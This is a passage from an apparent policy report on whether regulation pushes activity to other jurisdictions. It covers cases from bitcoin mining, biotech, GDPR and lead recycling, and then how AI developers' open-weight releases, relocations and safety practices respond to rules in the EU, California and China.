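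A good deal of Chinese mining also never left. Reported Chinese activity fell to zero in July and August 2021, then reappeared in September at 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it more likely that many miners had kept working and had disguised their location through foreign internet connections until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The data come from the internet addresses that miners reveal when they pool their computing power, and miners can fake these. On this measure, Ireland and Germany together had 9% of the world's mining in August 2021, although there was little or no evidence of real mines there.

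Comparing China's loss of mining power with the rest of the world's gain can badly overstate how much mining moved. In May 2021, miners worldwide made roughly 160 quintillion guesses a second, about 44% of them (70 quintillion) in China. In January 2022, they made about 188 quintillion, 21% of them (about 40 quintillion) in China. China had therefore lost about 30 quintillion, while the rest of the world had gained about 58 quintillion. Dividing the gain by the loss gives a leakage of more than 190%, but relocated machines cannot explain all of the growth outside China, and nearly half of it was probably new capacity. By the same rough figures, China kept more than half of its mining power despite a total ban.

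The hidden mines also lasted. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had 14% of the world's mining in late 2025, the third-largest share, while the ban was still in force. Miners who go underground escape supervision as completely as those who emigrate, so counting only the emigrants understates how much oversight a regulator loses through a ban.

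A destination can tighten its own rules once newcomers cause trouble. Kazakhstan, an early favourite among the departing miners, soon did so. After power cuts in late 2021, its government raised taxes on mining and started to pursue unregistered miners. The country's mining power fell by about a tenth between October and January.

### Whether mining became dirtier

Some Chinese provinces justified their bans on environmental grounds, so it matters whether the miners moved to places with dirtier electricity. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) combined the location data with each country's mix of power plants. It estimated that renewable sources supplied an average of 41.6% of Bitcoin's electricity in 2020 but only 25.1% in August 2021. Emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by 17%, from 478 to 558 grams of carbon dioxide.

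Their explanation is plausible. Miners used to spend the rainy season in Sichuan and Yunnan, where hydropower is plentiful, and the rest of the year in provinces that burn coal. After the ban they lost the hydropower, and many moved to Kazakhstan, whose coal plants are older and less efficient than China's.

The size of the change is much less certain. The location data cover only 44% of mining, and the estimate describes August 2021, when Chinese miners were probably hiding behind foreign addresses. If many of them were still using hydropower in Sichuan, the true change was smaller. The supposed miners in Ireland and Germany bias the estimate in the other direction, because those countries have fairly clean electricity. De Vries and colleagues calculate that removing them would raise emissions per unit by another 3%.

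Later figures suggest that the effect faded. A 2025 Cambridge report put renewables at 42.6% of mining's electricity and nuclear power at 9.8%, according to Crypto News' *Why Bitcoin is Getting Greener* (2025). De Vries and colleagues had estimated almost the same renewable share for 2020, though with different methods.

Such averages may make the industry look cleaner than it is, because a new mine makes power companies run additional plants, and those often burn fossil fuel. According to a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, cited in the wiki article *Environmental impact of bitcoin*, fossil-fuel plants met 85% of the extra demand from the 34 largest American mines. The ban probably made mining dirtier for a while, but nobody has established by how much or for how long.

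### BASF's plant biotechnology

In January 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to North Carolina. It would also close two smaller research sites, in Germany and Sweden, and cut about 140 jobs in Europe. BASF said that consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe did not accept genetically modified crops, so it made no business sense to develop crops to be grown there.

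The company also had good reason to be frustrated with regulators. Its Amflora potato, which produces starch for industrial use, received EU approval in March 2010 after more than 13 years. Hardly anyone planted it, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013.

The EU's approval rules for growing GM crops are market-based. They apply to any company that wants to sell seed to European farmers, so BASF could not escape them by moving to America. It moved because it had given up on selling to those farmers and wanted to be near its remaining customers. A market-based rule can therefore lead to relocation if it destroys the local market, because the company then has less reason to keep its researchers nearby.

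Only part of the activity moved. BASF stopped developing its potatoes for Europe, which was an exit rather than a relocation, and kept research groups in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium. It already had a large office in North Carolina. Farmers in the Americas had been planting GM crops for more than 15 years, so some of the business would probably have moved there whatever rules Europe adopted. Public hostility to GM crops is also hard to separate from regulation, since the same voters shaped both.

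### American stem-cell scientists

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but many had to buy separate equipment so that no federal funds supported the work. Observers predicted a brain drain to Britain, Singapore and other countries with more permissive rules.

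The best-known departure was Roger Pedersen's move from the University of California, San Francisco, to Cambridge in England. Pedersen announced it in July 2001, before Bush's decision, so uncertainty about the coming policy may have mattered as much as the policy itself. In a survey published in 2006, the policy researcher Aaron Levine found that American stem-cell scientists had received more job offers than other biomedical scientists, especially from abroad. But not every offer leads to a move, and demand for experts in a fashionable new field would have been high anyway.

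Publications are better evidence of the overall effect. In 2012, Furman, Murray and Stern used a difference-in-differences design to compare American research on these cells with the level they estimated for a world without the restriction. American research was initially 35% to 40% below that level. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and the gap then narrowed. Researchers at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners led the recovery.

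So most American scientists found ways around the restriction without emigrating, partly because it limited funding but left the research itself legal. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, so scientists who wanted to move could do so within the United States. A count of emigrants would also miss leakage through foreign partnerships, where part of the project moves abroad while the scientist stays.

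### Clinics in permissive jurisdictions

Moving a single medical procedure is much easier than moving a career. In 2016, John Zhang, a New York fertility specialist, helped a couple have a baby by combining the mother's genetic material with a donor's egg, to avoid passing on an inherited disease. American regulators did not permit the procedure. Zhang's team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where Zhang said there were no rules. Britain had legalized similar techniques in 2015, but only under license. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

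Only one step of the work had to be done abroad, and Zhang chose a place with no oversight rather than one with a licensing system. Critics of AI regulation fear this pattern, but the case involved one patient and a doctor who remained in New York, under the FDA's jurisdiction.

Later ventures have looked for permissive places from the start. Minicircle, a company from Austin, Texas, tested a muscle-building gene therapy in Próspera, a privately governed zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, and paying customers have since flown there for it. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up that wants to edit human embryos to prevent disease, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from reviewing proposals to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

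The FDA's rule is market-based because a company cannot lawfully sell an unapproved gene therapy in the United States, no matter where it developed the therapy. Customers get around the rule by traveling abroad for treatment, but airfares, prices and fear keep their number small.

Permissive jurisdictions can be short-lived, too. Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in 2022, and its supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera still operates while it fights the government in international arbitration, but few companies would want to put an expensive laboratory on land whose legal status is in doubt.

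Like the chip smuggling mentioned earlier, these cases are responses to bans. A company that could get approval at home after a few months of tests would have much less reason to go to Honduras.

### Why a market-based rule gives little reason to move

Suppose complying with a rule costs a company C, moving costs M, and the regulated market is worth V. Under a production-based rule, a company that moves saves C and keeps V, so it gains if C is greater than M. Under a market-based rule, moving saves nothing unless the company also gives up the market, in which case it saves C but loses M and V. If it gives up the market and stays where it is, it still saves C but loses only V. A company that wants to avoid a market-based rule therefore does better to withdraw from the market than to relocate.

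This reasoning does not cover cases like BASF's, where the company had located there partly for the market it lost. It also holds only if regulators can enforce the rule against a company abroad. As discussed earlier, they have little leverage over a laboratory that gives its model away and earns nothing in their market.

GDPR is mainly market-based but partly production-based. A company established in the EU must follow it for all its users, including those in Brazil or Japan, whereas an American company must follow it only for users in Europe. If this extra burden were heavy, European products should have become less competitive in the rest of the world.

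Li, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation*, tested this for mobile apps. This is the study mentioned earlier, which found that foreign apps did better in the EU after GDPR. They recorded the 30 most popular free apps each day in 155 national versions of Apple's App Store, from March 2017 to April 2019, and identified the country where each app's publisher was headquartered. They used a difference-in-differences design on 27,745 pairs of publisher and user countries.

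After GDPR, European apps held fewer top 30 places in EU countries but did no worse than before outside Europe. The average national top 30 in the EU contained 9.4 European and 18.5 foreign apps before the law, and 7.7 European and 20.5 foreign apps after it (the publisher's country was unknown for the rest). With other influences taken into account, about 7% of the top 30 places passed from European to foreign apps.

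Several checks supported the result. Li and colleagues found no effect when they treated the law as if it had started in October 2017. The pattern also held among apps that were popular in the EU both before and after the law, so the disappearance of European apps cannot fully explain the shift. The shift was smaller for paid apps, which tend to collect less data, and larger in EU countries where people care more about privacy. This fits the researchers' view that GDPR made Europeans less wary of foreign apps, though they could not observe users' reasons directly.

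The study measures the replacement of European apps by foreign ones. It doesn't follow individual publishers, so it can't show whether any moved their headquarters. The foreign apps had to obey the same law when they served Europeans, so if they complied, users lost no legal protection by switching. Critics who count every foreign competitor's gain as a failure of regulation overlook this.

The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, shows what can happen when a foreign supplier does not comply. USDT and USDC are the two largest stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of one dollar. USDC's issuer obtained authorization under MiCA, but USDT's issuer did not apply, so several exchanges stopped offering USDT to European customers by the end of March 2025.

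*Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2026) compares four exchanges that have many European visitors with ten that are more global, over 15 days before and after the change. USDT trading fell by about 20% on the Europe-facing exchanges relative to the others, while USDC trading showed no clear change. Across all 14 exchanges, USDC's share of trading in the two coins rose only from 17.7% to 18.2%.

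The rule thus changed what some exchanges sold without any company having to relocate. The four Europe-facing exchanges handled only about 9% of all trading in the sample, so the worldwide total would hardly have moved even if every European had stopped using USDT. The flat total therefore doesn't prove that Europeans took their trading elsewhere, and the data cannot show who was trading on the global exchanges. A market-based rule may well leave total use of a foreign product almost unchanged when most of its users live elsewhere.

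### Harm at the destination: battery recycling

Most research on relocation counts companies, products or machines, which doesn't show whether anyone is worse off. The clearest evidence on that question comes from research on lead.

Recycling a car battery means melting down its lead, which can poison people who live nearby and is especially harmful to infants. In late 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. The American standard was production-based, meaning it applied to plants in the United States. Dealers could still truck used batteries to Mexico, and the recovered lead could come back for sale.

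Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen studied the consequences in a 2022 paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*. They found that lead in the air fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recycling plants increased production relative to similar industries. After the American rule, the health of babies born within two miles of the Mexican plants worsened relative to that of babies born slightly farther away.

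Families on both sides of the two-mile line live in the same towns and use the same hospitals, so a local recession or a change in medical care would have affected both groups. This makes the study stronger evidence than any of the fintech research above. The study also doesn't rely on the rise in exports alone, which would have exaggerated the rule's effect. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, set up by the United States, Canada and Mexico, estimated that net American exports of used batteries to Mexico grew roughly sixfold between 2004 and 2011, but that period began almost five years before the new standard.

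The study confirms that relocation can harm people who had no say in the rule. But people near the American plants breathed cleaner air, so the American standard didn't necessarily increase harm overall. The net effect depends on how many people lived near the plants in each country and how much lead reached them.

An important limit of the comparison with AI is that lead does most of its damage close to the smelter, so the Mexican plants harmed people nearby and not Americans. A dangerous open model could harm people anywhere, including in the country that drove its developer away. Unlike the United States with lead, a country that regulates AI therefore has a selfish reason to care about leakage.

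### When moving pays

Whether a company relocates to escape a production-based rule depends on what it would have to move. A hypothetical AI laboratory with 200 employees might face a duty that costs it $2 million a year. If the duty applies wherever the employees work, and moving each of them costs $100,000, relocating would cost $20 million and take ten years to pay for itself. If the duty applied only to companies incorporated in the country, the laboratory could register abroad for perhaps $50,000 and recover the money in nine days. Lawmakers can therefore discourage relocation by tying a duty to something expensive to move, or by applying it to any model offered in their market.

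Developers can move computing power more easily than staff. A laboratory can rent a data center abroad and run it from its existing offices, so it could easily avoid a safety requirement that applied only where training takes place.

New projects fall in between. A company that is about to open another office anyway pays little extra to put it in a different country, so even a modest duty could influence where it expands. This effect would take years to show up, and few of the studies above ran long enough to detect it.

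The table compares the cases. Its last column describes what researchers or reporters observed, since none of the cases has a reliable leakage percentage.

| Case | Type of rule | Cost of moving | Observed leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token offerings after the DAO Report | Mainly market-based | Low, often only a new registration | Europe gained roughly 5 to 14 offerings a month, with no visible fall in North America |
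| Bitcoin mining in China | Production-based ban | Moderate: portable machines, but they need cheap power | High: world capacity almost recovered in six months, though much Chinese mining stayed in hiding |
| BASF's plant biotechnology | Market-based approval | High, but BASF already had a US office | Partial: the headquarters moved, and work on European crops ended |
| US stem-cell research | Production-based limit on federal funding | High: scientists have to emigrate | Low: a few known departures, and a shortfall in research that later narrowed |
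| Gene therapy and embryo procedures | Mainly market-based, in effect a ban | Low for a single procedure, though patients must travel | A handful of cases |
| Mobile apps under GDPR | Mainly market-based | Moderate | About 7% of top places went to foreign apps under the same law; moves by publishers not measured |
| USDT trading under MiCA | Market-based | Low: traders can switch exchanges | Unclear: trading fell about 20% on Europe-facing exchanges relative to others |
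| US battery recycling | Production-based | Low: trucks carry the batteries | Substantial: exports and Mexican production rose, and infant health near the plants worsened |

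## What AI developers have done when rules tightened

AI safety laws are recent, but developers of open models have also reacted to other regulation, most visibly by withdrawing from markets. No laboratory is known to have shut down, or dropped an open model altogether, because of an AI safety law.

### Licenses that exclude Europe

A developer can withdraw an open model from a market by changing a few lines of its license. Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, did this with its Hunyuan models. The license for its image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0, grants rights only within a "Territory", defined as the world "excluding the territory of the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" (Tencent, 2025). Use outside the Territory is "unlicensed and unauthorized". The restriction also covers the model's output, so someone who makes a picture in Tokyo may not display it in Paris. Tencent's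 earlier video generator had excluded the same three places, according to *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*.

Meta's exclusion was narrower, covering only the EU and only multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In the terms for Llama 4, Meta states that the license rights "are not being granted to you if you are an individual domiciled in" the EU, or a company with its principal place of business there. Meta used the same words for Llama 3.2, and Durner found in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the model's pages on Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, also blocked access from the EU.

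Under the clause, Europeans could still use products that contain the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU may sell such products to Europeans and may have its own developers in Europe work on them. A programmer in Lyon could therefore adapt Llama 4 for an employer in Boston but not for a project of their own. The exclusion hurt European companies that wanted to build on the model but did little to reduce the European public's exposure to any risks from it.

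Both companies have since published models without geographic limits:

| Release | Date | Places the license excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama 3.2, multimodal versions | September 2024 | EU |
| Tencent HunyuanVideo | December 2024 | EU, UK, South Korea |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | EU |
| Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0 | September 2025 | EU, UK, South Korea |
| Tencent Hy3 | July 2026 | None |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | None |

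The timing suggests that the AI Act did not cause the exclusions, because they did not become more common as the Act took effect. Three of the four came before its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the two unrestricted releases came within weeks of those duties becoming enforceable in August 2026.

### The reasons the companies gave

Meta announced the exclusion in July 2024 and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the problem was GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public posts by European Facebook and Instagram users and sent them more than two billion notices. It had to pause the training in June 2024, and privacy regulators followed up with dozens of questions.

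Meta's other decisions that summer support this account. It planned to release its multimodal model in Britain, which has a nearly identical privacy law, because it considered the regulators there more predictable. It also promised Europeans its next large text-only model, Llama 3.1 405B, which by the earlier estimate took almost four times the computing power to train at which the AI Act's heaviest duties begin. If Meta had been trying to avoid those duties, it would have withheld that model first.

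Tencent does not explain the exclusions in its license and does not appear to have explained them elsewhere. The EU's AI Act cannot account for the whole list, because Britain has no comparable law and South Korea's AI law took effect only in January 2026. The EU, Britain and South Korea all have strict data protection laws, so privacy is a more likely common factor, but this is an inference from the list alone.

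Tencent's removal of its regional limits is easier to interpret. In April 2026, Tencent published a preview of its language model Hy3 under a community license of its own. The full version followed on July 6 under Apache 2.0, a standard license that allows use and modification anywhere (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*). On Tencent's download page, a user from the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback and removing the block. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* also describes the old limits as a hindrance to adoption. By then, Tencent was also working with the South Korean company Cafe24 to offer Hy3 to businesses.

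The new license also has a legal advantage. Tencent's old terms required services with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which disqualifies a model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. Apache 2.0 has no such requirement. Hy3 uses 21 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed about 79 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as any of the open models in the earlier table. Hy3 therefore probably qualifies for the exemption, and below the threshold the AI Act gives developers some reason to be more open.

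Meta also released an open model a month later, eight days after the EU's enforcement powers began. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, also under Apache 2.0.

### Manus's move from China to Singapore

The best-known relocation of an AI company in recent years was Butterfly Effect's move from China to Singapore. In March 2025, the Chinese start-up launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks, such as researching a market and building a website about it. The company moved its headquarters a few months later. According to press reports, about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China moved, and it dismissed most of the others.

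American policy gave Manus strong reasons to move from China to Singapore. In April 2025 the California venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. The US Treasury then asked about the deal under new rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Manus also relied partly on Claude models, which Anthropic does not offer in China. In Singapore the company could more easily raise American money, use American models and sell to customers who distrusted Chinese software, but none of these reasons to move came from a safety rule.

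The case is also weak evidence of how open-model labs would behave. Manus built its product on other companies' models and sold subscriptions, so it had no training cluster to leave behind and no weights to publish.

The Chinese government still had power over Manus after the company left China. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began examining the deal within weeks, and in April 2026 the country's economic planning agency prohibited it and told the parties to undo it. A government can retain power over a company that has moved its staff and legal home, particularly if its founders or technology still have ties to the old country.

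### Whether open-model developers have left California or the EU

No developer of open models is known to have left California or the EU because of an AI safety rule, though some AI developers have threatened to leave or come close to leaving.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California because of a dispute over the company's conversion from nonprofit control, not over safety testing. OpenAI denied any plan to move.

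Mistral, Europe's leading developer of open models, joined a July 2025 letter from European companies that asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The EU did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, but Mistral stayed in Paris and signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies those duties. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, gave up competing with the largest language models in 2024, but its founder cited commercial reasons, saying that having a European model was not enough to sustain a business.

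Elon Musk's companies come closest to a counterexample. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas. He blamed a state law about pupils' gender identity in schools. The following month he endorsed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which has published the weights of some older Grok models. The purchase put a California lab under a Texas company a month after SB 53 took effect, but Musk presented it as a way to build data centers in space, so it would be a mistake to count it as a move away from AI regulation.

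The lack of departures is evidence against the claim that developers have already begun leaving in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that regulation does not move development, because few developers have crossed the laws' thresholds and new projects abroad are hard to count.

### A model of how open to be

When a developer closes a model's weights, it is hard to tell whether a rule caused the decision, because developers also close weights to make money. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to consider both motives together. The two players in its formal model are a developer with a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" company that adapts it to a particular use.

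Openness, ω, runs from 0 to 1. A value near 0 means customers can only send requests to the developer's servers, and 1 means everything is public and anyone may use it for any purpose. The regulator announces a threshold θ. A developer whose model is less open than θ incurs a penalty p, which represents the duties from which open models are exempt. The developer and the specialist bargain over how to divide the revenue, the developer chooses ω, and the specialist then decides how much to invest in improving the model.

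The developer's payoff is

U = (εω + δ(1 − ω)) × α₁ − α₀ω − c × α₁(1 − ω) − p

with p applying only if ω is below θ. Here α₀ is the model's performance before adaptation and α₁ its performance afterward, which also equals the revenue. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, ε is the value of a good reputation from openness, and c is the cost of hosting. A more open developer gives up sales and spends more on documenting and safely releasing the model, but gains reputation and saves on hosting.

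If the developer compares staying closed with opening just enough to meet the threshold, the two are equally attractive when

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

A smaller penalty leaves the model closed.

Suppose a model earns $100 million a year and is already so good that the specialist adds almost nothing. The developer keeps 60% of the revenue, reputation is worth up to 15%, and hosting costs 1%. The developer makes $59 million, before any penalty, if it keeps the model closed. If the threshold is 0.2, opening the model that far cuts the developer's sales income from $60 million to $48 million and adds $3 million in reputation. Documentation and release cost $20 million and hosting costs $0.8 million, leaving $30.2 million. Meeting the threshold therefore costs the developer $28.8 million.

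A penalty of $5 million would not change this developer's mind. It would pay and stay closed, and nobody would gain any openness. With a penalty of $40 million it would open the model to exactly 0.2 and no further. If the threshold were 0.5 instead, opening would mean a loss of $13 million, so a penalty above $59 million would keep the model off the market entirely. (The figures are invented, and they hold the revenue split fixed, whereas in the full model regulation also changes the bargain.)

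The results are more encouraging for weak models. A developer may keep such a model closed even though the specialist could greatly improve an open version, and in that case a moderate penalty can make both companies better off. With stronger models, a rule that forces openness mostly transfers income from the developer to the specialist.

Qiu and colleagues' penalty falls on models that are not open enough, whereas critics of safety regulation worry about rules that make openness more expensive. The penalty resembles the AI Act below the threshold for systemic risk, where open models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Above the threshold, the costs that the duties impose on both open and closed models don't affect the comparison between them.

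A safety rule can give a developer a reason to keep a model's weights closed if complying costs more for an open model, for example because it must be tested with its safeguards removed. Suppose a developer gains $10 million a year more from publishing the weights than from keeping them closed. A rule that costs $5 million a year either way doesn't change that advantage. If the rule costs $5 million for a closed model and $20 million for an open one, the extra $15 million exceeds the benefit of publishing, and the developer is $5 million better off keeping the weights closed. A legislator who wants to keep open models available should therefore pay more attention to this difference in compliance costs than to the total.

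Qiu and colleagues' economic model leaves out competitors, a second country to move to and harm from misuse. They chose its cost functions for convenience and did not estimate them from data, so it is useful for the direction of an effect but not its size. Even without regulation, the developer in their model increasingly prefers to keep its AI closed as the AI improves, because customers will pay for it as it is.

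### Why Meta closed its weights and then reopened them

Meta changed course twice in 2026. In the spring it kept Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, closed, although no law forbade Meta to publish it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, explained that the model's chemical and biological abilities before safeguards had crossed the company's own "high risk" threshold, and that the model in its current form was "not suitable for open sourcing" (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*).

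In August Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests commercial and political motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and releasing open models would set the company apart and strengthen its case for government support. At the release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked Washington to remove hurdles for American open models. One disadvantage he named was access to training data, which safety rules do not govern.

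In September, Meta still would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. That would have been a natural time to cite European rules as a reason to stay closed, but on October 15 Meta published a model that its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time.

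Meta set its own conditions for the release. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company gave the model extra safety training and said that it met the thresholds of an internal risk framework. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang attributed that decision to security and performance.

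In Qiu and colleagues' model, a company that only wants to maximize its income opens its second-best AI model and keeps its best one closed, as Meta did. Meta's safety concerns may still be sincere. Safety and profit both favored keeping Muse Wonder closed, so the decision can't show which mattered more. Regulation is an unlikely cause, because Meta became more open just after the EU's rules became enforceable.

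Alibaba's moves also look commercial. It had been selling access to its strongest "Max" models without publishing them since January 2025, and Chavez reports that it was signaling a more closed approach in early 2026. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. On August 5, 2025, three days after the AI Act's duties for new models began, it published its first open-weight language models since 2019.

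No developer in these examples closed its weights after a government imposed a filing or testing duty. A company might still close its weights in anticipation of a rule, and it would have little reason to announce this. DeepSeek's new approval step for open releases, adopted while Beijing was revising its export controls, could be such a case.

### What ties AI development to a place

Manus could move quickly because it needed little more than people, laptops and rented models. A laboratory that trains large models needs thousands of specialized chips, and the United States controls exports of the best ones.

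Until recently, Chinese developers could get around those controls by renting Nvidia's chips in other countries. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies now need an export license to use a computing cluster in an overseas data center if it is roughly equivalent to 750 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips.

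By a rough calculation that assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 chips would need about four months for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 13 months, and one at the American threshold of 10^26 more than ten years. Under such a limit, a Chinese developer without a license can therefore still train a respectable model abroad but is unlikely to train a leading one.

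The early effects are consistent with this. Moonshot canceled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released a model a quarter of that size.

The rule does not fully explain Z.ai's delay. American laboratories had also begun to block distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and this had already delayed GLM-5.5. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to the article, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that losing distillation completely could put them nine months behind the best American models, up from three to six. The article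 names no source for this internal estimate, and it was published a week after the rule took effect, too early to measure the rule's impact.

The November rule depends on who the customer is, so it is neither production-based nor market-based, and Moonshot gained nothing by using a data center in Indonesia. Laboratories can easily rent computing power abroad, but only as long as the country that controls the chips allows it.

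It also makes the most feared form of relocation unlikely. An American or European laboratory that moved to China to avoid a safety report would give up easy access to the chips it needs to compete. Moving to Singapore or the United Arab Emirates would have fewer drawbacks, though American export policy applies there too. Replacement is a more realistic worry than relocation, because Chinese developers are already established and the new limits seem likely to slow them by months rather than stop them.

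Staff may also refuse to move, which makes it harder for a laboratory to relocate. If two-thirds of its researchers stayed behind, as most of Manus's employees in China did, the loss would far exceed the $100,000 per person assumed in the earlier relocation example. Researchers who stay can usually find another job nearby, often with a competitor.

Investors and customers also influence where AI developers locate. This applies even to developers that give their models away, because they still need funding for training. Manus moved closer to American investors, while a laboratory that left California would be moving away from them. Businesses that pay for AI services care where a supplier is legally based, which was part of Singapore's appeal.

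All these ties are stronger for large laboratories than for small ones. A team of five that fine-tunes existing models could work from almost anywhere. The developers with the heaviest duties would therefore also find it hardest to leave.

### Predictions about the California bills

California's AI bills are the closest thing to a test of the relocation argument, because opponents publicly predicted their effects. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener answered that leaving would not help, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Other opponents, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, worried most that the bill's shutdown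 requirement would harm open models.

Newsom's veto left all these predictions untested, and they do not apply to the milder SB 53. OpenAI's tone changed with the bill's content. In 2025 it asked Newsom to accept companies' federal or European commitments in place of separate state rules, which was more a complaint about duplicated paperwork than a prediction that developers would leave. Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

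SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Eleven months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all still headquartered in California, and Meta published Muse Spark Open from there. That release is weak evidence of whether the law discourages openness, because the law's duties probably did not apply to the model. With 42 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

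Eleven months is also a short time to observe four companies. If each had a 5% chance of leaving in any given year, the probability that all four would still be there after eleven months is about 83%. With a 20% chance each, it is 44%. The absence of departures would be surprising only if the yearly chance were about 50%, which lowers the probability to 8%. This is enough evidence to reject the prediction that most large developers would leave at once, but not enough to tell whether the law drives nobody away or drives away a company every few years.

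## Whether models made elsewhere are less safe and reach the same users

No developer of open models has visibly left California or the EU over a safety rule, but foreign competitors can still replace developers that a rule holds back. This makes the world less safe only if those competitors are less careful and their models reach the same users.

### Two meanings of "less careful"

A country can be "less careful" because its rules are lax or because its developers take few precautions, and one can occur without the other. Developers in a country that makes companies register their models may still barely test for dangerous abilities. Companies in a country that requires almost nothing may test a good deal because they worry about the risks, lawsuits or their reputation.

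Whether developers' practices or government rules matter more depends on how development shifts abroad. A laboratory that relocates keeps its staff and habits, so the main change is in the rules it has to follow. If a foreign competitor replaces it, users get a model built by different people with different habits. Replacement is the more realistic worry for AI, so foreign developers' practices matter more than their governments' rules.

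The rules described earlier are stricter in China than in the United States, but China's rules mainly cover content and technology transfer and could leave dangerous abilities untested.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' practices. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Grades run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

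| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Scores of the graded companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Documents, plus testing for the largest models | Mistral 0.33 |
| China | Security assessment before public launch, registration of some exports | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 |
| United States | Voluntary federal testing, documents in California | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65 |

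The jurisdiction with the strictest testing rules has the company with the worst score, so a country's rules are a poor guide to what its developers do. The figures don't establish that strict rules make developers careless, because the index covers only nine companies and stopped collecting evidence two months before the EU could enforce its duties.

American companies averaged 1.78 and Chinese ones 0.74, but American scores varied widely, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. All three Chinese companies and Mistral failed in risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities. None of the Chinese companies had published a safety framework. The reviewers thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership", which implies that the regulation achieves something. Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current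 harms, a category that includes standard safety benchmarks and user privacy. Both got a C-, ahead of Meta's D-.

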